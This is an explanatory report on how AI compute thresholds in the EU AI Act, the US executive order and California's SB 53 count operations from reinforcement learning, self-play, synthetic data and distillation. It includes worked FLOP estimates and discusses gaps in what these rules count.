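# Do training compute thresholds capture capability gained from self-play, reinforcement learning and synthetic data?

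## What a compute threshold is and why computation stands in for capability

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, the law presumes that the model needs extra scrutiny, and its developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set it at 10²⁶. Operations are a practical stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate them before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

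The evidence that training compute tracks capability comes mainly from models that learn to predict human-written text. Developers now also train models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, having them play against copies of themselves, and feeding them text that other models wrote. It is much less clear whether compute tracks capability equally well in those kinds of training, and the answer depends partly on which operations are counted.

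### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as a whole number times a power of a fixed base (12.345 as 12345 × 10⁻³). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, is a separate quantity. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

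A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The model generates text using only forward passes. It predicts a token, appends it to the text and predicts the next.

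Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and expresses the error as a number, the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The backward pass contains two calculations, one for the effect of the parameters and one for the effect of the intermediate values inside the network. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, according to the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

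- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- computation for generating text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it on 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 405 billion × 1,000, or 2.43 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 8.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a third as much. Its entire pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Llama and found a gap of only about 6 per cent. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network,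 so only the active parameters go into the formula.

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the machines:

- training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, usually 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, that cluster would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say most large training runs last two to four months.

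Across 23 models with enough published detail to try both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This difference is tolerable for a legal threshold that is a factor of ten from the next one. The difference in coverage matters more. The hardware method counts everything the chips did, including activities that no formula covers, but it can't separate two activities that share the same chips. The parameter method can separate them if its formula includes a term for each. If a developer bought text generated by another company's model, it has no hardware records for the computation used to generate that text.

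### Where each kind of training spends its operations

*Pre-training* uses text that already exists and takes 6 operations per parameter per token. For a long time it accounted for almost all training compute. Erben and colleagues' self-described educated guess is that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1 per cent of the compute used for its pre-training.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own training material. It makes several attempts at a task (rollouts), a fixed rule or a separate reward model scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the FLOP per parameter for each token of a rollout: 2 to generate it, 2 to run it through a frozen reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far,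 and 6 for the update. The total is 10, or 8 without the reference copy; a reward model would add more forward passes. This assumes that the model trains on every rollout. If a developer generated ten rollouts and trained on one, generation would take 20 FLOP for every 6 used in the update.

*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which the model plays against a copy of itself, so the games supply the training data. Game-playing programs often examine many possible continuations before choosing a move, running a forward pass for each position. Playing can therefore take far more computation than learning. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, used several hundred times as many operations to generate a move as to train on it.

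With *synthetic data*, one model generates text and another trains on it. The first uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, and the second uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token it trains on. The text is generated once but can be used to train any number of models, so it is hard to say which model's total should include the computation used to generate it.

*Distillation* works similarly, except that the student is trained to imitate a particular teacher. The student copies either the teacher's written answers or, in a stricter form, the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If the teacher has 405 billion parameters and the student has 8 billion, then for each token the teacher's forward pass takes 810 billion operations and the student's training takes 48 billion. Neither figure includes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train a teacher like Llama,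 even though the student's abilities derive from them.

### From computation to risk

Heim and Koessler support thresholds because training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk to society. They consider each of these correlations imperfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They claim only that no other measure available so early is a better proxy.

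The link between computation and loss is the best measured. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, on some 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When model size and the amount of data were in the right balance, loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as many operations lowered it by about 11 per cent. This relation held across eight orders of magnitude of computation. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell roughly in step. Researchers usually call this kind of regularity a "scaling law".

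Kaplan and colleagues chose text because people can express and test most reasoning tasks in language, and because so much of it exists. Text prediction also has properties that make a clean curve more likely. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, point out that a text collection stays the same while the model trains, and that its loss has a fixed meaning in information theory. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data, which change as it improves. The rewards depend on the designer's judgment, and the average score may stay flat for a while and then jump even though learning has been steady.

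Reinforcement learning can still be predictable. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and measured them by Elo rating, as in chess, instead of average score. They based the ratings on which of two agents did better on the same set of levels. Every tenfold increase in training compute then added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend predicted the results of larger runs. They cite two earlier studies that found similar regularity for AlphaZero, a self-play program, in two-player games. But each slope applies to only one game, and a Craftax rating can't be converted into a measure of ability at anything else. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. The trend also broke down during one stretch of training in Craftax, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

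For language models, the evidence on reinforcement learning covers a range of computation much narrower than eight orders of magnitude. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that performance early in a training run predicted later performance well, but that different training methods reached different maximum levels. Two developers could therefore use the same number of operations and end up with models of quite different strength. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extrapolated reliably in mathematics up to about twice the computation already observed, but more erratically in coding and planning.

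Some evidence still supports using computation as a proxy for capability. Shen and colleagues pre-trained small models on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss after pre-training predicted how well a model solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If this carries over to models hundreds of times larger, which nobody has shown, the amount of computation spent on pre-training remains informative even after reinforcement learning. However, for the smallest model in this comparison, the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total grew.

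The link from loss to capability is looser. Heim and Koessler note that models got worse at some tasks with scale, though performance on several of those tasks recovered with further scaling. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because tests that accept only the exact answer hide gradual progress. Erben and colleagues find that computation correlates weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict the score on any one of them. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that techniques developers apply after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

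They nevertheless recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the computation used in pre-training, because the scaling laws described pre-training and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. The most they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. The argument from scaling laws still partly holds, but the figures for fine-tuning date from before developers put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning.

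How much risk a model's capabilities create depends heavily on factors outside the model that training compute does not measure, including who wants to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong.

The literature in favour of thresholds is small and its authors overlap. Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, the article by Pistillo and colleagues, and the paper with Koessler, so the three works are not independent findings.

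### Selecting models and ranking them

Because training computation is only loosely linked to capability, how a regulator uses the count matters a great deal. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with later tests determining the safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give it the same role. They would have capability tests trigger safety measures and use direct estimates of risk as support until those estimates become more reliable. European law already uses the number of users as a similar filter for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of its service, and this rule can work even if a platform with 60 million users is no more dangerous than one with 50 million.

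Training compute suits a threshold partly because outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing a developer's secrets. For a given training method, a developer also can't reduce it without weakening the model. A compute threshold spares small organisations because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost roughly $7 million and 10²⁶ cost $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental.

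Compute would have to track capability much more closely to rank models than to select which ones get a closer look. In a reliable ranking, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would consistently be better than one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, but better algorithms or a good round of reinforcement learning can easily reverse that order. The reversal is harmless for a filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, since both models exceed the threshold and get a closer look. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute as a filter, and suggest that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than try to track a fixed level of capability over the years.

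A compute threshold that includes a weak model wastes some of the developer's and the regulator's time, but one that misses a strong model may leave it unexamined. Training methods therefore threaten a threshold mainly when they produce a strong, broadly capable model with little counted compute. A large gain on top of a base model that already exceeds the threshold is much less of a problem. Erben and colleagues worry that developers might stop building larger base models and keep improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute, so that capability rises while the count hardly changes, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. A fixed threshold would still cover those models if their pre-training had crossed it. But the same study recommends raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow, which could leave those models below it.

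## How the EU AI Act counts training computation

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, but its main guidance on which operations to count is one sentence in a recital, a numbered explanation that precedes the law's articles. The European Commission gave the details in guidelines in July 2025, and these mostly determine how much self-play, reinforcement learning, synthetic data or distillation adds to a model's total.

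### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers of these models, whom the Act calls providers, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also does so if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision, which include benchmark results and the model's reach.

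If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and under Article 52 the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. This period starts when the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training starts because developers plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run and, if the estimate is too low to require notification, to keep tracking the total afterwards. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

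A provider can use its notification to argue that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue in the meantime, and it can't rely on safety measures it has taken or planned. Its best argument is usually that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which it can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission doesn't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as the best models improve, while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore trigger the presumption and still have a good case for leaving the category.

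The Commission can also designate a capable model whose training compute is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Designation is slower because someone must first recognise what the model can do, while the threshold can trigger a notification before the model is trained.

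### Which models are general-purpose

The 10²⁵ threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't depend on how the model learned, and recital 97 mentions reinforcement learning alongside self-supervised learning, which includes next-token prediction.

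The European Commission uses an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose, because no list of tasks could settle every case. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. One of the Commission's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, set the threshold at 10²² FLOP in an earlier draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several small models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had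 trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

The criterion includes a requirement about outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. One of its examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to play chess or video games. This is ten times the required computation, but the model fails the criterion because it produces only moves. Its narrow range of tasks also supports excluding it. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses enough computation and generates text, so it meets both parts of the criterion, but the Commission still excludes it if transcribing is all it can do well. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if it can do many different tasks competently.

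A developer could therefore spend 10²⁶ FLOP on chess self-play without Article 51 applying, because it covers only general-purpose models. That is sensible as long as the skill doesn't extend beyond the game. Programming models are harder to classify. The AI Office had given a model trained only on code as an example of one whose provider could argue that it was too narrow to count as general-purpose. The final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a kind of text, so whether a very strong programming model counts as general-purpose depends on a case-by-case judgment of how much else it can do.

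### What goes into the total

Recital 111 says that cumulative training computation includes computation used before deployment for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives no complete list because methods change too quickly, but the annex to the guidelines has examples of computation that counts and computation that does not.

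Every operation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters counts, whatever the stage of training. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones. If a developer merges the parameters of existing models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, the computation used to produce those parameters also counts.

Synthetic data counts if it is not publicly accessible. The provider must include the forward passes that generated it, even for samples that it threw away. The annex gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and it requires the developer to count all 100, because finding the 10 required making the others. Suppose that the generator and the trained model are the same size and that all samples are equally long. Generating one sample takes 2 units and training on one takes 6:

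- generation: 100 × 2 = 200 units
- training: 10 × 6 = 60 units

Generation makes up 200 of 260 units, or about 77 per cent. If the developer kept all 100 samples, the share would fall to 25 per cent. If it kept 10 but used a generator ten times as large as the trained model, the share would be 97 per cent. Strict selection and large generators thus make generation the largest use of compute, and a count limited to the training step would miss most of the total.

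The rule can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might pre-train a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then has a model of the same size generate 10 trillion tokens (1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and trains on the best trillion (0.42 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The total is about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold, but it would be only 8.8 × 10²⁴ without the generation step.

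The count excludes public synthetic data because, the European Commission explains, providers may be unable to tell it from other public material. As worded, the annex excludes this data regardless of who published it, so the developer in the example could apparently bring its total back under the threshold by putting its generated text online.

The annex also exempts several kinds of computation that take place around a training run. Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) are exempt because they measure capability without adding any. Exploratory research is exempt if it helps the model only through what people learned from it. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data are exempt too, but developers and regulators could dispute what separates a failed experiment from discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the computation for all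 100 counts, whereas none of it counts if the developer discards the whole batch as useless.

To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. These repeated calculations are also exempt from the count, so a provider that estimates its total from chip usage should subtract them.

The exemptions most relevant to newer training methods cover other models that help train the main model. A provider need not count the computation used to train a teacher for distillation, a reward model, or a value function, which estimates during reinforcement learning how well an attempt is going. Under the general rule, the computation used to run a teacher or reward model should still count, because the teacher's answers are synthetic data and the reward model's scores contribute directly to the main model's abilities.

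When a developer distils a model, the computation used to run the teacher counts if the answers are private, but the computation used to train the teacher doesn't. With Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher, a student of 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of private answers would have a total of about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 94 per cent of it from running the teacher. That is less than a tenth of the threshold. If the developer had started from Llama's parameters instead, the new model's count would have included all of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This difference matters for the small models that several developers have distilled from much larger ones.

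Providers may use any estimation method, including the chip-based and parameter-based formulas, as long as they believe the result is accurate within 30 per cent. They must document their assumptions. The margin covers the typical gap between the two methods, but it also means that a good-faith estimate can fall on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵.

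### How rollouts fit in

The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they clearly belong in the cumulative total because they contribute to the model's capabilities and are model-generated data that the developer normally keeps private. By analogy with the 100 samples, rollouts that the developer discards before the update also count, as do the forward passes of any search through possible moves or answers during training. The European count is therefore fairly complete for language models trained by self-play.

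A provider could still undercount its training compute by applying the annex's parameter-based formula only to the tokens used in updates. The formula has no term for generation, so the total would leave out the compute used to generate the rollouts.

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. It means the cumulative total for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk. For all other models, it includes only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The Commission uses this narrower meaning in the 10²³ test for general-purpose models and in part of the rule on modified models.

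Whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update is open to argument. On a strict reading, only the update counts, which is 6 of the 8 operations per parameter per token in reinforcement learning without a reference copy. If the developer generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on, the strict count falls to 6 of 26 operations, or 23 per cent. With a lot of search during play, the share would be close to zero. On a broader reading, the rollouts count too, because the model would have nothing to learn from without them. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase in their proposal and include self-play under it.

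The strict reading would also affect the distilled student, whose own training on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The student would fail the 10²³ criterion even though its cumulative total is well above it. The compute criterion alone would therefore misclassify the model, although the Commission could still classify it as general-purpose based on its capabilities.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

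A company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

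The Commission made the criterion relative because further training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. But a third of a very large model's training computation can exceed the systemic-risk threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning for that model without becoming a provider under the criterion. If the company didn't know Llama's total and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be a quarter as high.

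A second gap affects models just below the threshold. If a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so on this criterion nobody is the provider of the improved model. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission treats all further development by the original provider, even after release, as part of one model's life, so the added compute counts towards that model's total. This partly addresses the concern that developers will keep improving old base models instead of training new ones, but only for developers who improve their own models.

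The narrow definition of training compute can make the one-third criterion for modifiers still harder to meet. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the strict reading would count only the updates, so a company that uses much more compute on rollouts than on updates could use several times the nominal third without meeting it. However, the criterion is only indicative, and the actual test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission also describes the criterion as forward-looking, since few modifications reached that level in 2025.

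### A different way of drawing the line

The Commission had outside advice on these questions. In their study for its Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose to count an operation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

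The second question is meant to separate reusable data from data tailored to one model. Self-play games count because they reflect how the model plays at that moment and are much less useful for training a different one. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero. Ordinary synthetic text doesn't count, because a developer can store it and use it to train any number of models, as with human-written text.

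The study applies the test to direct preference optimisation, a method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. AllenAI, an American research institute, used it for its 405-billion-parameter model Tülu. Several models, including Tülu, answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and the developers sorted them into pairs. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer, and the training raised the probability of the better answers relative to the worse ones. The study excludes the answers and grades, which could be reused for other models, but includes the frozen copy's calculations and the training itself. These took 8 operations per parameter for each of 150 million tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. Tülu's average score over a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Under the Commission's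 guidelines, the answers and grades would also count unless AllenAI had made them public.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model | Counts | Counts |
| Rollouts and self-play games | Count under the general rule | Count |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Doesn't count |
| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
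| Running a teacher to supply token probabilities | Counts unless the output is public | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | Don't count |

The main disagreement is over private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues point out that it is reusable and that the computation behind it is hard to measure. The same sample may have taken one attempt or a hundred, depending on how strict the selection was. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers don't disclose their computation. Erben and colleagues also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data worse than one that buys it. But they concede that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among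 the activities that enhance a model. This left the Commission little room to exclude it altogether.

Reusability is also a somewhat unstable criterion, because tokens tailored to one model can be useful to another. For example, developers can save a reasoning model's successful rollouts and train other models on them. The Commission's criterion, whether the data are public, is easier to check but less related to capability, because a model learns the same amount from a set of answers whether or not its developer has published them.

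Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on how to count computation for models built from other models. They consider ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that a developer combines into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest using the largest single count, 10²⁵, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that this would let developers hide computation by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule counts the computation behind all the combined parameters, which suggests a total of 10²⁶.

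To reduce paperwork, the study proposes letting providers leave activities out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 per cent of total training compute. The figure comes from the gap between the two methods of estimation. Providers would report both estimates and take their geometric mean. Each estimate differs from that mean by about 18 per cent on average, which the study rounds up to 20. Any activity smaller than this would fall within the measurement error.

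That is reasonable as a matter of measurement, but it fits less well with what is known about later training, where small amounts of computation can bring large gains. The authors acknowledge this in discussing Tülu, and propose letting the authority demand figures for any activity it considers risky. A 20 per cent allowance is also large near the threshold. A developer that tracked 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and left out just under a fifth of the total could have used about 1.1 × 10²⁵. An estimate based on chip usage would reveal the omission, provided the work ran on the developer's own chips.

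The study recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. It argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ would include earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than the AI Office could examine properly. Its projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to about 2,000. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below a 10²⁶ threshold, and would stay below it even if a developer doubled its total compute with reinforcement learning. The study proposes relying on designation for smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

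### Whether developers can trace synthetic data

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count computation used to generate synthetic data. It argued that this computation has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture. It said that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, and that isolating the computation behind the parts they do use is "technically infeasible".

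The final guidelines keep the requirement and contain no direct reply to the objection, but their rules make the task easier than the objection suggests. A provider doesn't have to find out which samples were kept, because the discarded ones count too. It needs the size of the generating model and a rough number of generated tokens, and the European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent overall. For a very large model, an error in the generation estimate has little effect on the total. If a 70-billion-parameter generator produced 10 trillion tokens for a model with a total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generation would account for 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than 4 per cent of the total, so even a threefold error would stay within the 30 per cent margin.

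The objection is stronger where generating synthetic data makes up most of the total, as it does when a large teacher model produces the data for a small student. If the teacher belongs to another company, its size may be secret, and the provider can only guess at the operations per token. The guidelines also don't explain how to divide the computation used to generate a dataset when several models are trained on it. As the guidelines are worded, all of that computation would count toward each model's total, even though it took place only once.

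The position paper also asked for a threshold of 10²⁶ and for the option of testing capabilities instead of counting computation. It warned that adding a modifier's computation to the original model's total could make companies avoid small safety improvements for fear of crossing the threshold. The one-third rule largely removes that problem for outside modifiers, but it creates the gap just below the threshold. The problem remains for an original provider whose model is at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

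### The law since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it has held since 2025, and intends to use its formal powers when these dialogues prove insufficient.

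The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in 2026, did not change the threshold. The version of Article 51 from 27 July 2026 still has 10²⁵ and no marked amendments. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

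The Commission can change the threshold without another amending law. Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators, both by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to the copy of the consolidated Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, it can also set methods of measurement and calculation for the technical documentation that providers must keep. Changing what counts is easier, because the lists of included and excluded computation are in guidelines that the Commission can revise itself. It could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ without changing the exemption for teacher models, or keep the present threshold and start counting part of a teacher's training. A higher threshold would release models with large totals from the presumption, whereas changing the exemption would mainly affect small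 models that learned from large ones.

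## What American laws count, and the lower line for biological data

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. American compute thresholds have come from a 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, and from state laws. The main threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and the rules on what to count are much shorter than the European ones. The executive order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data, which is the clearest attempt so far to set a separate threshold for one kind of training data.

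### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on powerful models, including their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set more precise conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³. Because the order counted integer operations, developers couldn't avoid the requirement by training in whole-number arithmetic.

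The order had no rule for fine-tuning. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the model passed the threshold only if the two were added together. The order didn't specify whether to add them, whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic data, or whether a company that built on someone else's model had to count the operations already used to train it.

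In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would have defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the duty to report depended on a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and the rule left unclear whether several runs on the same model would be counted together. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the Bureau had finished it.

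### California, New York and Illinois

States passed their own laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with international rules up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The executive order had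 left open whether reinforcement learning and later changes counted.

SB 53 counts the computing "for" reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention rollouts, the attempts a model generates during that training, but a developer can't do reinforcement learning without them. Whether they count matters for models near the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning updates, and generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on. Generation then takes 20 operations for every 6 in the update, or another 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.12 × 10²⁶ with the rollouts, which is over the threshold, and 7.2 × 10²⁵ without them, which is under it.

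By contrast, the definition doesn't clearly count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which developers usually do before a training run. In the earlier European example, counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data put a 70-billion-parameter model just over the EU threshold. If the model and its generator were ten times larger, the European Commission's method would give about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The natural reading of SB 53 leaves out generation and gives 8.8 × 10²⁵, so the model would fall short of California's threshold.

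A distilled student is even less likely to reach the threshold, because SB 53 has no clause that adds the compute from the teacher's original training run to the student's. If the student starts from an existing model's parameters, that model's training seems to count, but the law's duties may still not apply to anyone. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. If one company adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to another company's 9 × 10²⁵, the model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, yet on a plain reading neither company used 10²⁶ itself. The EU's one-third rule leaves a similar gap, but California's is wider because a company that modifies another's model has to use the full 10²⁶ itself to be covered.

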